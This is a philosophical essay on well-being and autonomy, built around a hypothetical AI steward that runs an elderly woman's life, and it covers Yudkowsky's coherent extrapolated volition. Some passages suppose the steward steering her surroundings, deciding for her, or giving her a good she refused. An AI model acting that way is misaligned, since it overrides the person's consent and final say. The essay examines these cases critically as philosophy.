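The steward could avoid all these difficulties by changing what Agnes wants, and desire theorists have trouble explaining why it shouldn't. As Yu points out in *Hidden Desires*, their theory seems to imply that a person considering only her own interests should be neutral between satisfying a desire she has and replacing it with an equally strong one that she then satisfies. If the new desire is easier to satisfy, replacing the old one looks like the better plan.

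Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, imagines a billionaire who offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you. You could never go back, but you would get a pill that gradually makes you want the new life and stop missing the old one. You would end up with far more of what you then want. Heathwood says he wouldn't take the offer, though he thinks the new life would be better for him.

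Heathwood argues against judging the new life by the desires a person has now. Someone with no wish to try an unfamiliar cuisine may love it once she tries it, and it would be strange to deny that the meal was good for her. Judging by actual desires also makes the verdict depend on the choice, because the new life would have been worse for you than the old one if you refuse it, but is better if you accept it.

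Parfit imagines offering to inject you with a drug that makes you wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose, which you can always satisfy at once. The doses are neither pleasant nor painful. If we judge a life by adding up its satisfied desires, he has improved yours. Parfit thought this absurd, and concluded that we should count only what people want for their lives as a whole. Heathwood doubts that anyone could want something so strongly, know that she was getting it, and feel no pleasure. If the doses are pleasant and harmless, he sees little difference between taking the drug and coming to love a daily cup of coffee.

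Desires also shrink without any pill. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster discussed the fox in the fable, who can't reach some grapes and comes to think they are sour. Elster called preferences that change in this way adaptive. The change happens to the fox because the grapes are out of reach, whereas someone who trains herself to live simply chooses to want less. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time often limit their desires to what seems possible, so satisfied desires can hide how badly off they are. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum made a similar argument about women who had grown used to going without adequate food or clean water.

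Sen and Nussbaum proposed looking instead at what people are able to do and be, which they called capabilities. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, apply this approach to AI. They hold that an AI system assists someone only if it helps her advance the plans and projects that matter to her. They represent her freedom as the set of ways of living open to her, counting only imaginable ones that are relevant to some life plan she might adopt. This measure would detect a steward that had merely taught Agnes to expect little. But the nameless good seems to fall outside their model, since she can't imagine it or plan for it.

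Suppose that after ten years Agnes no longer misses the school or the market, and wants only for her neighbours to nod to her in the lane, which they do. She may have grown fond of the place, or she may have given up. The plain desire theorist counts both cases the same way, because she gets what she wants in each. Elster would ask whether her wishes changed only because the old village was out of reach.

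The philosopher Serene Khader is more cautious about distrusting people's preferences, because those with few options often make sensible bargains. She would call Agnes's modest wishes adaptive in the troubling sense only if they conflicted with her basic flourishing, bad conditions had produced them, and Agnes would probably change them in better conditions. Agnes is healthy, safe and well fed, so it isn't obvious that her conditions are bad. If they are, it is because she can't make sense of the place she lives in, so the test would be whether she would probably change her wishes if she could.

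## What the person would want if they understood

To ask what Agnes would want if she could make sense of her village, we have to look past what she wants now. People often do this for one another when someone has made a small mistake. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, so a friend who knows this and hands him box A does what he asked but doesn't help him get the diamond.

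Ideal adviser theories apply the same thinking to everything that could be good for someone. In these versions of the idealised-preferences theory, a person's good is whatever her informed self would recommend to her. Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author who writes as crazy88 trace the idea back at least to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. It resembles hypothetical consent and substituted judgement, the legal standard of choosing what someone would have chosen if able, but it is only a theory of benefit.

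### Agnes-Plus

The American philosopher Peter Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, set out the best-known version. Applied to Agnes, it has four steps.

1. Take Agnes as she is.
2. Give her unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and every fact about her body, mind, history and circumstances. Call the result Agnes-Plus.
3. Ask Agnes-Plus what she would want Agnes to want, or to seek, if she were to find herself in Agnes's actual situation.
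4. Whatever would satisfy that is good for Agnes.

What Agnes-Plus wants for herself doesn't count, because she and Agnes need different things. For example, someone who wants to see a film has to look up when it starts, but her fully informed self already knows the time.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller abroad who feels wretched and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this and would want to drink clear fluids if he were in Lonnie's place. The fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and circumstances. Lonnie-Plus's recommendation reflects those facts, but it isn't what makes the fluids good for him. In *Facts and Values*, Railton describes his approach as hardening up values, so that we stop treating them as separate from facts.

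The cure passes this test easily, unless Agnes-Plus knows of a side effect that Agnes would mind. Agnes-Plus would also see everything the steward sees in the village and could say whether the village was still what Agnes had cared about. If Agnes never had a view about which features of the village mattered most, Agnes-Plus would have to form one.

The nameless good is a harder case because Agnes-Plus must understand it, which takes concepts that no lessons could give Agnes. She can't want Agnes to want it, because Agnes can't form the thought. But Railton's wording also allows her to want Agnes to seek it indirectly, such as by accepting whatever the steward has in mind. Whether she would want that depends on what the good does for someone who can't appreciate it. If it is like a novel in a language Agnes could never learn, Agnes-Plus might treasure it herself and still see no point in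 leaving it on Agnes's shelf. So the theory doesn't automatically favour the steward, even if the steward is right about how wonderful the good is.

We would also have little evidence that Agnes-Plus had judged correctly. Railton expects a person to do better when her real interests are met. Tad, a traveller in the same state as Lonnie, drinks clear fluids and perks up, while Lonnie stays listless. But the nameless good is neither health nor peace of mind, so we can't expect Agnes to perk up if she gets it.

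### The same facts in a different order

In 1988 the philosopher David Velleman objected to a similar theory by Richard Brandt. He argued that how strongly a fact moves us depends on how we represent it, whether in figures, a photograph or a story, and that no representation is neutral. So "what she would want if she knew the facts" has no single answer until someone chooses a representation, and the facts don't determine which one to choose.

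The order in which someone learns things can also affect what they want. A person who has eaten lamb for years before visiting a slaughterhouse may keep eating it, while one who visited as a child may never start, even though both end up knowing the same things.

Suppose that Agnes-Plus has yet to learn what it is like to have the nameless good, and what her old friends go through when they can no longer reach someone who has it. If she learned the first of these before the second, it would move her 6 points towards accepting. If she learned the second before the first, it would move her 6 points towards refusing. But whichever she learns first makes her less easily moved, so the other has only half its effect.

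| | Starts with the good itself | Starts with the friends |
|---|---|---|
| After one lesson | +6 | −6 |
| Effect of the other lesson | −3 | +3 |
| **Final advice** | **Accept (+3)** | **Refuse (−3)** |

Neither adviser believes anything false or has made a mistake in logic, and each knows that taking the lessons in the other order would have reversed her advice. Either adviser might try to correct for this by counting both lessons at full strength, which gives 6 − 6 = 0 and no advice. But she can't call the halving a distortion without knowing how much each lesson ought to matter to her, which the exercise was supposed to establish.

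Railton saw the difficulty. He argued that we have fairly definite ideas about how a small change in someone's beliefs would change her desires, and that a long series of small changes could take her to full information. This works only if the order of the changes makes no difference in the end, which he admitted was a big "if". He also observed that people with similar beliefs tend to have similar desires, so fixing all of a person's beliefs might fix most of her desires as well. This observation is some evidence about ordinary people, but much weaker evidence about an adviser who knows everything.

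It may be better to accept that there is sometimes no single answer. In a discussion of *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of this debate by the writer Gwern, one commenter suggests that if some well-informed selves recommend one life and others recommend another, we can call the two lives incomparable. A theory of well-being can allow this, just as a definition of baldness can leave some cases undecided. But the steward could then no longer justify giving Agnes the nameless good on the grounds that she would want it if she understood, because an equally well-informed Agnes would refuse it.

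### Lives that one mind cannot compare

The philosopher David Sobel argued in 1994 that even a single adviser could not do what the theory requires.

1. To judge some lives accurately, Agnes-Plus must experience them from the inside.
2. Experiencing one life can make her unable to experience another as the person living it would.
3. So if she keeps her memories as she goes from life to life, she will get some of the lives wrong.
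4. If she instead forgets each life before starting the next, she must get all the memories back at the end in order to compare them. Remembering a life from that new point of view may be very different from living it.
5. Either way, she can't be relied on to compare all the lives accurately.

The monastery orphan shows why someone might accept the second premise. He has no conception of any other life, which is part of what his life is like, and Agnes-Plus can't experience that while remembering what it was like to be a gardener.

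Sobel also pointed out that her outlook would change over time, which leaves us with a series of advisers who may disagree. Listening to the one who is living the life in question doesn't always help, though it seems natural. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, imagines someone who will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she stays single.

Several replies reject the standard of accuracy that Sobel sets. Gwern points out in an outline that no decision procedure is free of error, so an argument against every adviser who might make a mistake would rule out every procedure. Gwern also cites a doctoral thesis in which Anton Tupa argues that one can know the relevant facts about a life without taking up the point of view of the person living it. These replies seem good enough for most choices, since we already compare careers we have never had, sometimes quite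 well.

Sobel also worried that Agnes-Plus might go mad from living so many lives, or that she might look at Agnes's life as we would look at our own after severe brain damage and conclude that Agnes would be better off dead. Gwern dismisses both, arguing that Sobel treats an ideal mind too much like a human one. But it becomes less obvious that Agnes should take Agnes-Plus's advice as Agnes-Plus becomes less human.

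### Whether Agnes should listen

Connie Rosati's 1995 objection concerns this loss of authority. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her article, Rosati starts from the premise that what is good for a person must connect with what she cares about. To appreciate all of Agnes's options, Agnes-Plus may need emotional capacities that Agnes lacks, and with them she may come to care about things that don't matter to Agnes. Her recommendations may then not connect with what Agnes cares about, and so may not identify what is good for Agnes. In Norlin's comparison, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her would want it.

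Rosati also doubted that such an adviser could exist. A person deciding whether to become more sympathetic or more obtuse is choosing which sensibilities to develop. Rosati thought that an adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she would have no character of her own on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that this makes the adviser hard to imagine but doesn't prove her impossible.

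Others have tried to bring the adviser closer to the person. Beaulieu (1997), in a thesis on Rosati's argument, treats a person's ideals as part of what motivates her, so Agnes-Plus must consider the kind of woman Agnes hopes to be. Norlin suggests limiting the adviser to what the person is capable of knowing. That would probably satisfy Rosati, and it gives sensible results for Lonnie and the cure. It would also cover the village if Agnes could eventually learn to see what the steward sees. But the adviser could not reach a verdict on the nameless good, since she would understand it no better than Agnes does.

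A change in what someone cares about isn't always a loss of authority. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, mentions Scrooge, who comes to value warmth over money, and we think he is better for it. Petersen suggests that we can learn our final goals by making our beliefs and aims fit together better. But coherence alone can't show that a change is an improvement. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. In Scrooge's case, it helps that the ghosts win him over with scenes from his own life, which he can understand while he is still a miser.

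David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who thinks that our attitudes determine what is good should want to improve those attitudes. We put a fresh battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch determined the time, it could never be slow. A defender of ideal advisers can answer that people often have attitudes to things they have misidentified. Lonnie wants something to settle his stomach and wrongly thinks that milk will do it, so correcting his belief serves a wish he already has. This is a good answer, but it justifies only correcting mistakes, not giving Agnes new ways of caring about things.

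### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should act on our coherent extrapolated volition, his term for what humanity would want under improved conditions.

| Clause | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Knew more | Correct mistakes of fact, such as Fred's about the boxes |
| Thought faster | Find what more thought, or better thought, would lead us to prefer |
| Were more the people we wished we were | Set aside desires we would disown, such as Fred's wish to kill a man he hates, when Fred himself believes that hatred never justifies killing |
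| Had grown up farther together | Include how people would influence one another |
| Converges rather than diverges | Where our future choices are unpredictable, leave the options open and wait for us to decide |
| Cohere rather than interfere | Give more weight to strong and settled wishes, so that a determined 10 per cent might block a confused 60 per cent |
| Extrapolated as we wish | Use only those desires that we would want the process to use |
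| Interpreted as we wish | Let the process rewrite or replace itself |

The proposal extrapolates everyone together, so its answer about the village may differ from Agnes's. Yudkowsky worried that infants or people with Alzheimer's disease, if extrapolated individually, might not want rescue in any sense the rest of us would recognise. But he was uncomfortable with overriding individuals. In a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he says his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf.

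Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. At a short distance, she would agree as soon as someone explained the wish. At a medium distance, it would seem obvious to her only after long education and argument. At a long distance, she would find it "blankly incomprehensible". Agnes's village is at a medium distance if she could learn to recognise it, while the nameless good is at a long one.

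Yudkowsky wanted distant extrapolations to count for much more when they warn against something than when they call for it. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our remote future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for no reason we can grasp. He thought this was probably a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but might be a poor reason to fill their lives with cheesecake. By this rule, the steward could protect Agnes's chance of having the nameless good, but should be very slow to give it to her. If the extrapolations became too chaotic, the AI should call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess. Before publishing, though, Yudkowsky had come to doubt whether the rule giving more weight to warnings belonged in the AI's starting program, where it might obstruct later improvements.

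Yudkowsky also expected that something about the future would horrify people alive today, however well things went. He suggested that most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000. So he was reluctant to give the present a veto over the future, but also to start the machine without anyone looking at the result. One option was a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The judge would have to tell a shocking improvement from a shocking mistake, and Agnes faces the same difficulty in her village. Yudkowsky said he could imagine turning the world over to an incomprehensible volition, but he would want to understand the reason for doing so.

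Agnes wouldn't learn that reason from the machine, because Yudkowsky thought seeing its reasoning would harm people. He thought they should work out their own philosophies instead of asking for the answers. But he hoped the resulting world would have few enough rules for everyone to learn. Agnes might then understand how her world worked without knowing why it worked that way.

Muehlhauser and crazy88 argue that the objections to ideal advisers matter less here, because Yudkowsky needs only a reasonably accurate way to find out what is good for people, not a definition of it. They suggest simulating many versions of a person, each developed along a different path, and letting them vote and bargain in a kind of parliament, which avoids having to pick one adviser. But a parliament divided equally between the two versions of Agnes-Plus would deadlock over the nameless good unless they could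 trade votes on other questions. And as with Enoch's watch, a method can be accurate only if there is already a fact for it to get right.

In a comment on their article, Yudkowsky describes the basic method. The AI models how a person makes decisions, separates her aims from her beliefs, and runs the model again with its own, better beliefs in place of hers. If she is about to drink a glass of bleach, thinking it is water, the AI works out that she wants water. This is convincing because she and the AI mean the same thing by "water", whereas Agnes and her steward mean different things by "the village".

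### Choosing how to improve her

Someone also has to decide how to turn Agnes into Agnes-Plus, and giving her more facts won't settle everything. If Agnes wants both to stay close to her friends and to explore what they can't follow, she could know every consequence of each choice and still be torn. What Agnes-Plus wants may depend on how long she reflects, whom she talks to, and whether she trusts her first reactions or her calmer ones.

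If Agnes chose the procedure herself, she might choose badly, for instance by picking one that never exposed her favourite beliefs to criticism. We could instead use the procedure she would choose if she were wiser, but then we need another procedure to make her wiser. Her approval afterwards isn't enough either, because if the procedure turned her into a fanatic, she would probably still approve of it.

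Defenders of idealising can hope that most reasonable procedures give similar answers, and on some questions they probably do. It is hard to think of a sensible way of informing Agnes that would leave her wanting her hands to go numb again. If the procedures disagree, she could still treat her possible informed selves as advisers and make the decision herself. Listening to them is more useful if she is unsure what she values, and riskier if she has firm convictions they might talk her out of. But she can weigh their advice only if she has some idea what it is about.

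So the more the procedure has to change Agnes, the less the idealised verdict is her own. She needs a few more facts to judge the injections. She might need years of living among her new neighbours to judge the village, and those years could change her loyalties. She would need a different kind of mind to judge the nameless good. An ant is the extreme case. Conitzer imagines a council to work out what ants would want, but an ant that could follow the council's discussion would keep very little of what made it an ant. Similarly, Agnes-Plus can't understand the nameless good, and so has no opinion about it, unless her mind is different from Agnes's. With such a mind she may want it very much, but Agnes can still ask why that should matter to her.

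## Autonomy, endorsement and understanding as parts of a good life

An objective-list theorist can tell Agnes that the nameless good might benefit her regardless of what she, or any wiser version of her, thinks of it. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), which calls for AI that supports human flourishing as well as avoiding harm, gives a typical list of objective goods: meaningful relationships, autonomy, significant accomplishments, and a deep understanding of oneself and the world.

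The theory itself doesn't require Agnes to understand anything, but several items on the list do. The steward could restore her health while she slept, but it couldn't give her an accomplishment that way, or a friendship with a neighbour she can't understand. A future she can't understand might therefore give her plenty of some of these goods and very little of others.

The theory allows the nameless good to be another item on the list. Wall argues in *Autonomy and Options* that anyone who accepts one objective good should be ready to accept others, because the best objections to such goods apply to all of them. It would therefore be rash to insist that the list is complete. But philosophers usually decide what belongs on it by comparing lives that have a thing with lives that lack it, and no human can make that comparison here, so Agnes would have to rely entirely on what the steward tells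 her.

### Knowing and understanding

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard describes a father who tells his young son that faulty wiring burned down their house. The boy now knows why the house burned down, but he has no idea how wiring could start a fire. If he understood how, he could work out whether his grandmother's old wiring was dangerous too.

An honest steward could put Agnes in the boy's position on a very large scale. She could know more true things than anyone before her and understand few of them. Whether this is a loss depends on whether understanding is good in itself, and a comparison with archery suggests that it is. Enoch (2023) explains in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* that a skilled archer who hits the bullseye by a fluke has not fully achieved anything, because the achievement lies in hitting it through skill. Many philosophers think knowledge works the same way, so that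 we know something when we reach the truth by using our minds well.

Knowledge gained from other people fits this account badly. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey points out that a visitor who gets directions from a stranger then knows the way, though the stranger deserves most of the credit. Understanding fits it better, because nobody can understand something for you. If we value what people achieve with their own minds, Agnes loses something when she has only the steward's reports.

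How much she loses depends on what she fails to understand. Most of us have little idea how our phones work, and our lives don't seem much worse for it. Failing to understand the village matters more, because she lives among its people and can't tell what would count as helping them. The steward could also teach her superbly, so she might come to understand more music and history than before. Her understanding could then grow overall even as she lost her understanding of the village, which she needed most.

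### Achievement when nobody needs the work

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher welcomes the end of paid work but worries that machines will break the connection between what people do and what happens in the world. For example, if an AI cures a disease, no human has achieved the cure. He also worries that people will understand less of the world as systems they can't follow come to run it. Part of his answer is that people could flourish in games and virtual worlds, where they would still develop skills and win by their own efforts. People still play chess, even though computers have long been better at it.

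In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom considers a more extreme future in which technology makes even most leisure activities unnecessary. A pill could replace exercise, and a machine might be better than the parents at raising their children. Bostrom thinks some purposes would survive. People can adopt goals that only their own effort will meet, and a custom may require, or another person may want, something that only a particular person can give. A machine could tend the grave of Agnes's husband more neatly than she does, but it couldn't visit him in her place.

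These proposals preserve much of achievement, but only in activities that people can follow, since a player has to know what counts as winning. Agnes could win her village's chess tournament, but she couldn't claim to have saved the village. If she once kept a hospital ward running through a bad winter, that achievement was valuable partly because the patients needed her, and no game can reproduce that need.

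### Raz's three conditions

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described autonomous people as part authors of their own lives. Penner, in *Taking Raz Seriously*, sorts Raz's conditions for autonomy into three kinds. The person must have the mental abilities to form plans and carry them out, her circumstances must give her an adequate range of options, and her relations with others must leave her independent, which means that nobody coerces or manipulates her.

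Raz illustrated the second condition with two people who lack autonomy because of the kind of choices they have. A man trapped in a pit has enough food to survive, but can decide only trivial matters, such as when to eat and sleep. A woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that hunts her, so all her choices are about staying alive. A steward that took over everything difficult could leave Agnes very comfortable but, like the man, with only trivial choices.

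| Condition | The cure | The village | The nameless good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental abilities | She can ask for treatment and tell that it worked | Her mind is sound, but she can't plan around neighbours she doesn't understand | She can't form a plan that involves it |
| Adequate options | She has more, because she can use her hands | There may be many new ones, but she sees little point in them | It adds none that she could choose for its merits |
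| Independence | The steward respects it | The steward respects it unless it is steering her | The steward respects it if she is free to refuse |

The village fails mainly because it lacks adequate options. Wall argues that even valuable options do nothing for a person's autonomy if none of them engages her. He also argues that people who have built their lives around something need access to that particular thing. If the market drives family farms out of business, a man who has organised his life around farming may no longer have an adequate range of options, even if many other jobs are open to him. Agnes lost options of this kind when the school and market closed. But the steward can fairly reply that she would also have lost them in an abandoned village.

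Raz suggested a general test of whether someone's options are adequate: whether they let her exercise the capacities that humans have an innate drive to use, such as moving about, stimulating the senses, engaging the imagination and affections, and occupying the mind. Wall objects that the Old Order Amish community would pass this test, though he doesn't think the community supports autonomy. A well-run village that Agnes couldn't understand might pass too, since she could walk, paint and keep a dog there.

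The third condition is harder to check than it looks. Wall imagines a man with excellent judgement who isn't leading his life on his own terms, because another person controls his surroundings to steer how he uses that judgement. If the steward designs Agnes's surroundings and can predict her response to each design, it may be doing much the same thing without ever lying to her.

Raz also held that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something good. On that view, the steward could remove every bad option without depriving Agnes of anything valuable. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* concludes that his claim is too strong, and Wall thinks some people need access to bad options to have an adequate range. Both seem right, because if the steward had made it impossible for Agnes to neglect her sister, Agnes's loyalty would be less her own doing.

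### Having the final say

Enoch (2022), in *Autonomy as Non‐alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics*, treats the idea of being part author of one's life as central to the liberal tradition. The idea combines having the final say, which Enoch calls sovereignty, with living by values one accepts, which he calls non-alienation. The two usually occur together, but not in his example of a dieter who is about to give in to a dessert when his son takes it away. The son brings his father's life closer to the father's own commitments, but he makes the decision for him.

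An AI steward could run someone's whole life by values she accepts while giving her no final say. Agnes has always meant to write to her sister every week and give more to the hospice. Suppose the steward now sends the letters and the money, and runs everything else by her values more faithfully than she ever did. Wall, using a distinction from Amartya Sen, describes someone who always gets what she would have chosen but never gets to choose it. He thinks her life lacks something even if she is content, because she can't shape it herself.

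Giving Agnes a veto would restore her final say, but Enoch argues that full autonomy takes more than having the final say and living by one's values. He imagines a customer who keeps kosher but finds bacon tempting, and a cafeteria owner who helps him by placing the bacon away from eye level. The customer can still take the bacon, and when he doesn't, he lives by his commitments. But he avoids it partly because the owner moved it. Full autonomy would require him to succeed through his own powers, as the archer should, and live by his values *because* he had the final say and used it well.

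The steward could leave every decision to Agnes and still arrange things so that she nearly always decided in line with her values. By Enoch's standard she would be less than fully autonomous, because a good explanation of how she lives would have to mention the steward's arrangements. He accepts some outside influence, which nobody escapes, and lets people decide partly on the advice of experts. But Agnes has to be able to weigh the advice. If she can only accept or refuse the nameless good, she is like someone choosing between two sealed boxes, who can pick a box but has very little control over what happens to her.

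The village raises a different problem, because the steward says it embodies her values and she disagrees. Even an AI that had ended her final say couldn't simply assume that it had preserved the other half of her autonomy.

### Goods that leave a person cold

A list theorist can treat autonomy as one good among many, so enough of the others could make up for losing it. Some philosophers hold that nothing is good for a person without some response of her own to it. Railton wrote in *Facts and Values* that what is valuable for someone must connect with what he would find compelling or attractive, "at least if he were rational and aware". He thought it would be "an intolerably alienated conception" of a person's good to suppose that it might not appeal to him at all.

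This sounds right, but the sort of connection it requires isn't clear. On a strict version formulated by the philosopher Dale Dorsey, something is good for a person only if she values it. Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, objects that babies and dogs can't value things in this sense, yet health and happiness are surely good for them. He also imagines someone who spends his life eating, dancing and reading with great enjoyment but doesn't value enjoyment. That life still seems better than one spent staring at a wall without emotion.

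Fanciullo therefore requires only that having the good involve some positive feeling. In one of his examples, Ann has a tedious job, a manipulative family and a religion that shames her. On his view, these aren't good for her because nothing about them appeals to her. Being motivated isn't enough either, which Fanciullo shows with the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he sees but finds nothing attractive in doing so.

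The cure meets Fanciullo's requirement because Agnes enjoys using her hands. It's unclear whether the village does, because she likes the view from her window but would like it just as much if everyone had left. The nameless good fails if it leaves her unmoved, and the steward couldn't fix this by adding a pleasant sensation, because the good itself has to involve the feeling. In practice, it may be hard to tell whether a feeling is part of a good or only accompanies it.

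Railton's own wording favors the steward more, because he asks what would attract a person if she were aware of it. If Agnes would be drawn to the village once she saw what the steward sees, the village could already be good for her. The nameless good might also qualify, but only if Agnes would still be the same person once she was aware of it.

Fanciullo's requirement has an unwelcome implication for anyone who thinks understanding is good in itself. A woman who learns why her brother died may take no comfort or satisfaction from it. Fanciullo has to say that this understanding isn't good for her in itself, though she may have been right to seek it.

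### Does a good need the person's approval?

In his 1990 lectures *Foundations of Liberal Equality*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin contrasted two views of endorsement, which is a person's own approval of something as good for them. On the additive view, endorsement increases the value of something that is already good for the person. On the constitutive view, which Dworkin defended, nothing that someone has or does improves her life unless she endorses it. Suppose that a good is worth 10 and that, on the additive view, endorsement adds 3. On that view, Agnes gets 13 if she endorses the good and 10 if she doesn't. On the constitutive view, she gets 10 if she endorses it and nothing if she doesn't.

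The constitutive view is most convincing about things like religious devotion. If the authorities force a man to attend services he thinks are nonsense, his life doesn't seem better for it, even if the religion is true. The view is much less convincing about health. Suppose a man with pneumonia refuses antibiotics because he thinks doctors are frauds, and his daughter hides the drugs in his soup. Whether or not she should have, he is alive and back in his garden. Dworkin's defender can say that the medicine was only a means, and that the man does endorse the gardening it made possible.

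That reply doesn't work for a woman who thinks she deserves her migraines and disapproves when they stop, because their stopping is still good for her. Dworkin can answer that his claim concerns only what he called critical interests, interests in making a success of one's life, and that freedom from pain isn't usually one of these. This limit seems reasonable, but it means a steward could do Agnes a lot of good without her endorsement.

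Children also test this view. Dworkin thought that a child whose parents make her practise an instrument will probably agree later that it improved her life. But a baby who dies at six months never endorses anything, and her happy afternoons were still good for her. The view has to either leave her out or apply a simpler standard to her.

Some adult cases are also awkward for the constitutive view. Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to burn his unpublished manuscripts, including *The Trial*. If Kafka really thought they were worthless, the view implies that writing *The Trial* did nothing to make his life a success. Many people will find this hard to believe, though they may be confusing how good the book is with how good his life was for him.

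If we accept the constitutive view for larger matters, the village doesn't make Agnes's life more successful while she rejects it. The nameless good doesn't either, because she can't assess it. The steward couldn't solve this by making her approve, because Dworkin didn't count endorsement that comes from hypnosis or brainwashing.

### Authentic happiness

The philosopher L. W. Sumner looked at a person's satisfaction with her life rather than her approval of each thing in it. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), he argued that well-being is authentic happiness, which must be informed and autonomous. Gaps in a person's knowledge make her happiness uninformed only if filling them would change how satisfied she is. For her happiness to be autonomous, the values by which she judges her life must not come from indoctrination or manipulation.

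This handles deception well. Agnes's contentment in a fake village wouldn't be authentic, since the truth would destroy it. It also explains why methods people don't understand are usually harmless. Agnes doesn't know how the injections work, but learning how probably wouldn't make her less glad to be able to use her hands again, unless she learned that they had also wiped out ten years of her memory.

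The man with the soup is a harder case because he is happy in his garden but would be furious to learn what his daughter did. Sumner's test therefore seems to count against his happiness. But he could be furious with her and still glad to be alive, and only his gladness bears on how satisfied he is with his recovery. Babies can't judge their lives at all, so Sumner needs a simpler test for them, such as whether they are content.

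The nameless good is a harder case. Suppose it makes Agnes happier, and we ask whether the truth about it would change how she feels. If we call her happiness informed because she couldn't understand the truth and so it wouldn't change her feelings, then the less a person could understand, the more easily her happiness would count as informed, which can't be right. If we ask instead how she would feel if she could understand the truth, we need Agnes-Plus again, and we face the same disagreements about how to construct her.

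### Endorsing the arrangement

Agnes can't endorse each result, but she might endorse having a steward. Laukkonen and colleagues recommend something like this for AI that supports flourishing. They compare it to a doctor or lawyer whose judgement a client relies on while keeping the final choice, and they distinguish guidance that people authorise from goals that others set for them. For example, someone could choose an AI that helps her develop over the long term instead of one that just follows instructions.

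A person's endorsement of an arrangement can make that arrangement part of a life she approves of, but it doesn't extend to everything the arrangement produces. Suppose a woman tells her gardener to surprise her, and he clips the hedge into peacocks. If she hates the peacocks, she doesn't endorse them just because she hired him. The same is true of Agnes's view of the village.

Nothing she thinks about the nameless good could conflict with her general approval. But she endorses it only as "whatever the steward thinks best", a description that would fit a worthless gift equally well, so she is endorsing the steward's judgement rather than the good itself. That may be enough if our concern is that she shouldn't live under an arrangement she rejects, but not if we think, like Railton and Dworkin, a good has to mean something to the person who gets it.

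A single endorsement also can't keep a whole life autonomous. Wall distinguishes a life that someone autonomously chose from an autonomous life, in which she keeps making her own decisions. He takes the contrast from Mill's discussion of Mormon women who, as Mill saw it, freely entered polygamous marriages that then left them unfree. Wall allows people to bind themselves, as in an ordinary marriage, but not to give up nearly all their later choices. So to live autonomously, Agnes would need to keep deciding important things for herself, however sincerely she had welcomed the steward.

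Her endorsement might also grow. People often start something before they know what is good about it, as when someone who finds opera dull keeps attending because she suspects it has value she can't yet see. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this aspiration. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that AI assistance often assumes a settled goal when the person is still forming one. For example, a student may choose computer science because AI makes it look valuable, while AI is also changing what junior programmers do.

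Ji borrows the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting for a new life, which means facing the choice as one's own, and drifting into it by small steps. Agnes could drift into the new village if it changed a little each month and she never had to decide. She might end up just as content as if she had opted for it. Ji wants AI systems to admit what they can't predict about such choices and to leave people room to change course.

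The steward could do this with the village by introducing her to one neighbour and one of the new pastimes, and letting her stop if she saw nothing in it. After a year she might endorse the place for her own reasons. She can't aspire to the nameless good in this way because she can't try any part of it first, so her endorsement of it could only be trust in the steward.

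## Paternalism by a far more capable helper

Suppose Agnes turns down the nameless good, and the steward gives it to her anyway, certain that it would improve her life. This is paternalism, which means interfering with someone or deciding for her, without her consent, for her own good. People usually complain about paternalism because the helper has misjudged what is good for them. Agnes may not have that complaint, so if the steward has wronged her, it must be for some other reason.

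Gerald Dworkin, a different philosopher from Ronald, defines the idea in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. On his definition, a helper acts paternalistically towards someone if:

1. the act interferes with her liberty or autonomy,
2. the helper acts without her consent, and
3. the helper acts only because it believes this will improve her welfare, or otherwise promote her interests, values or good.

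Dworkin's definition includes the word "only", so if the steward changed the village partly for the sake of its other residents, that wasn't paternalism towards Agnes, though she may still object. The cure wasn't paternalism, because she asked for it, unless the steward hid something she had a right to know. Dworkin also writes "without" her consent, not "against" it, so the definition covers people who neither agree nor refuse because they don't know what is happening. It doesn't depend on whether the helper is right, and it leaves open whether paternalism is wrong.

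### The unsafe bridge

In *On Liberty*, Mill imagined a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. He argued that if there is no time to warn the man, anyone may pull him back, because he doesn't know about the danger and doesn't want to fall into the river. In *Paternalism*, Arneson (1998) defines soft paternalism as the view that we may, for someone's own good, restrict what she does only if her choice to do it wasn't substantially voluntary. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop the man even if he knew the bridge was unsafe and meant to die. Joel Feinberg, the legal philosopher who worked out the soft view in most detail, held that factors such as ignorance, compulsion and passing distress make a choice less voluntary.

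Helpers can correct someone's means or ends. In Dworkin's example, a man who jumps out of a window because he expects to float down is mistaken about means. We can restrain him without questioning anything he values. If he jumps because he thinks it is important to be spontaneous, we can justify stopping him only by rejecting his values.

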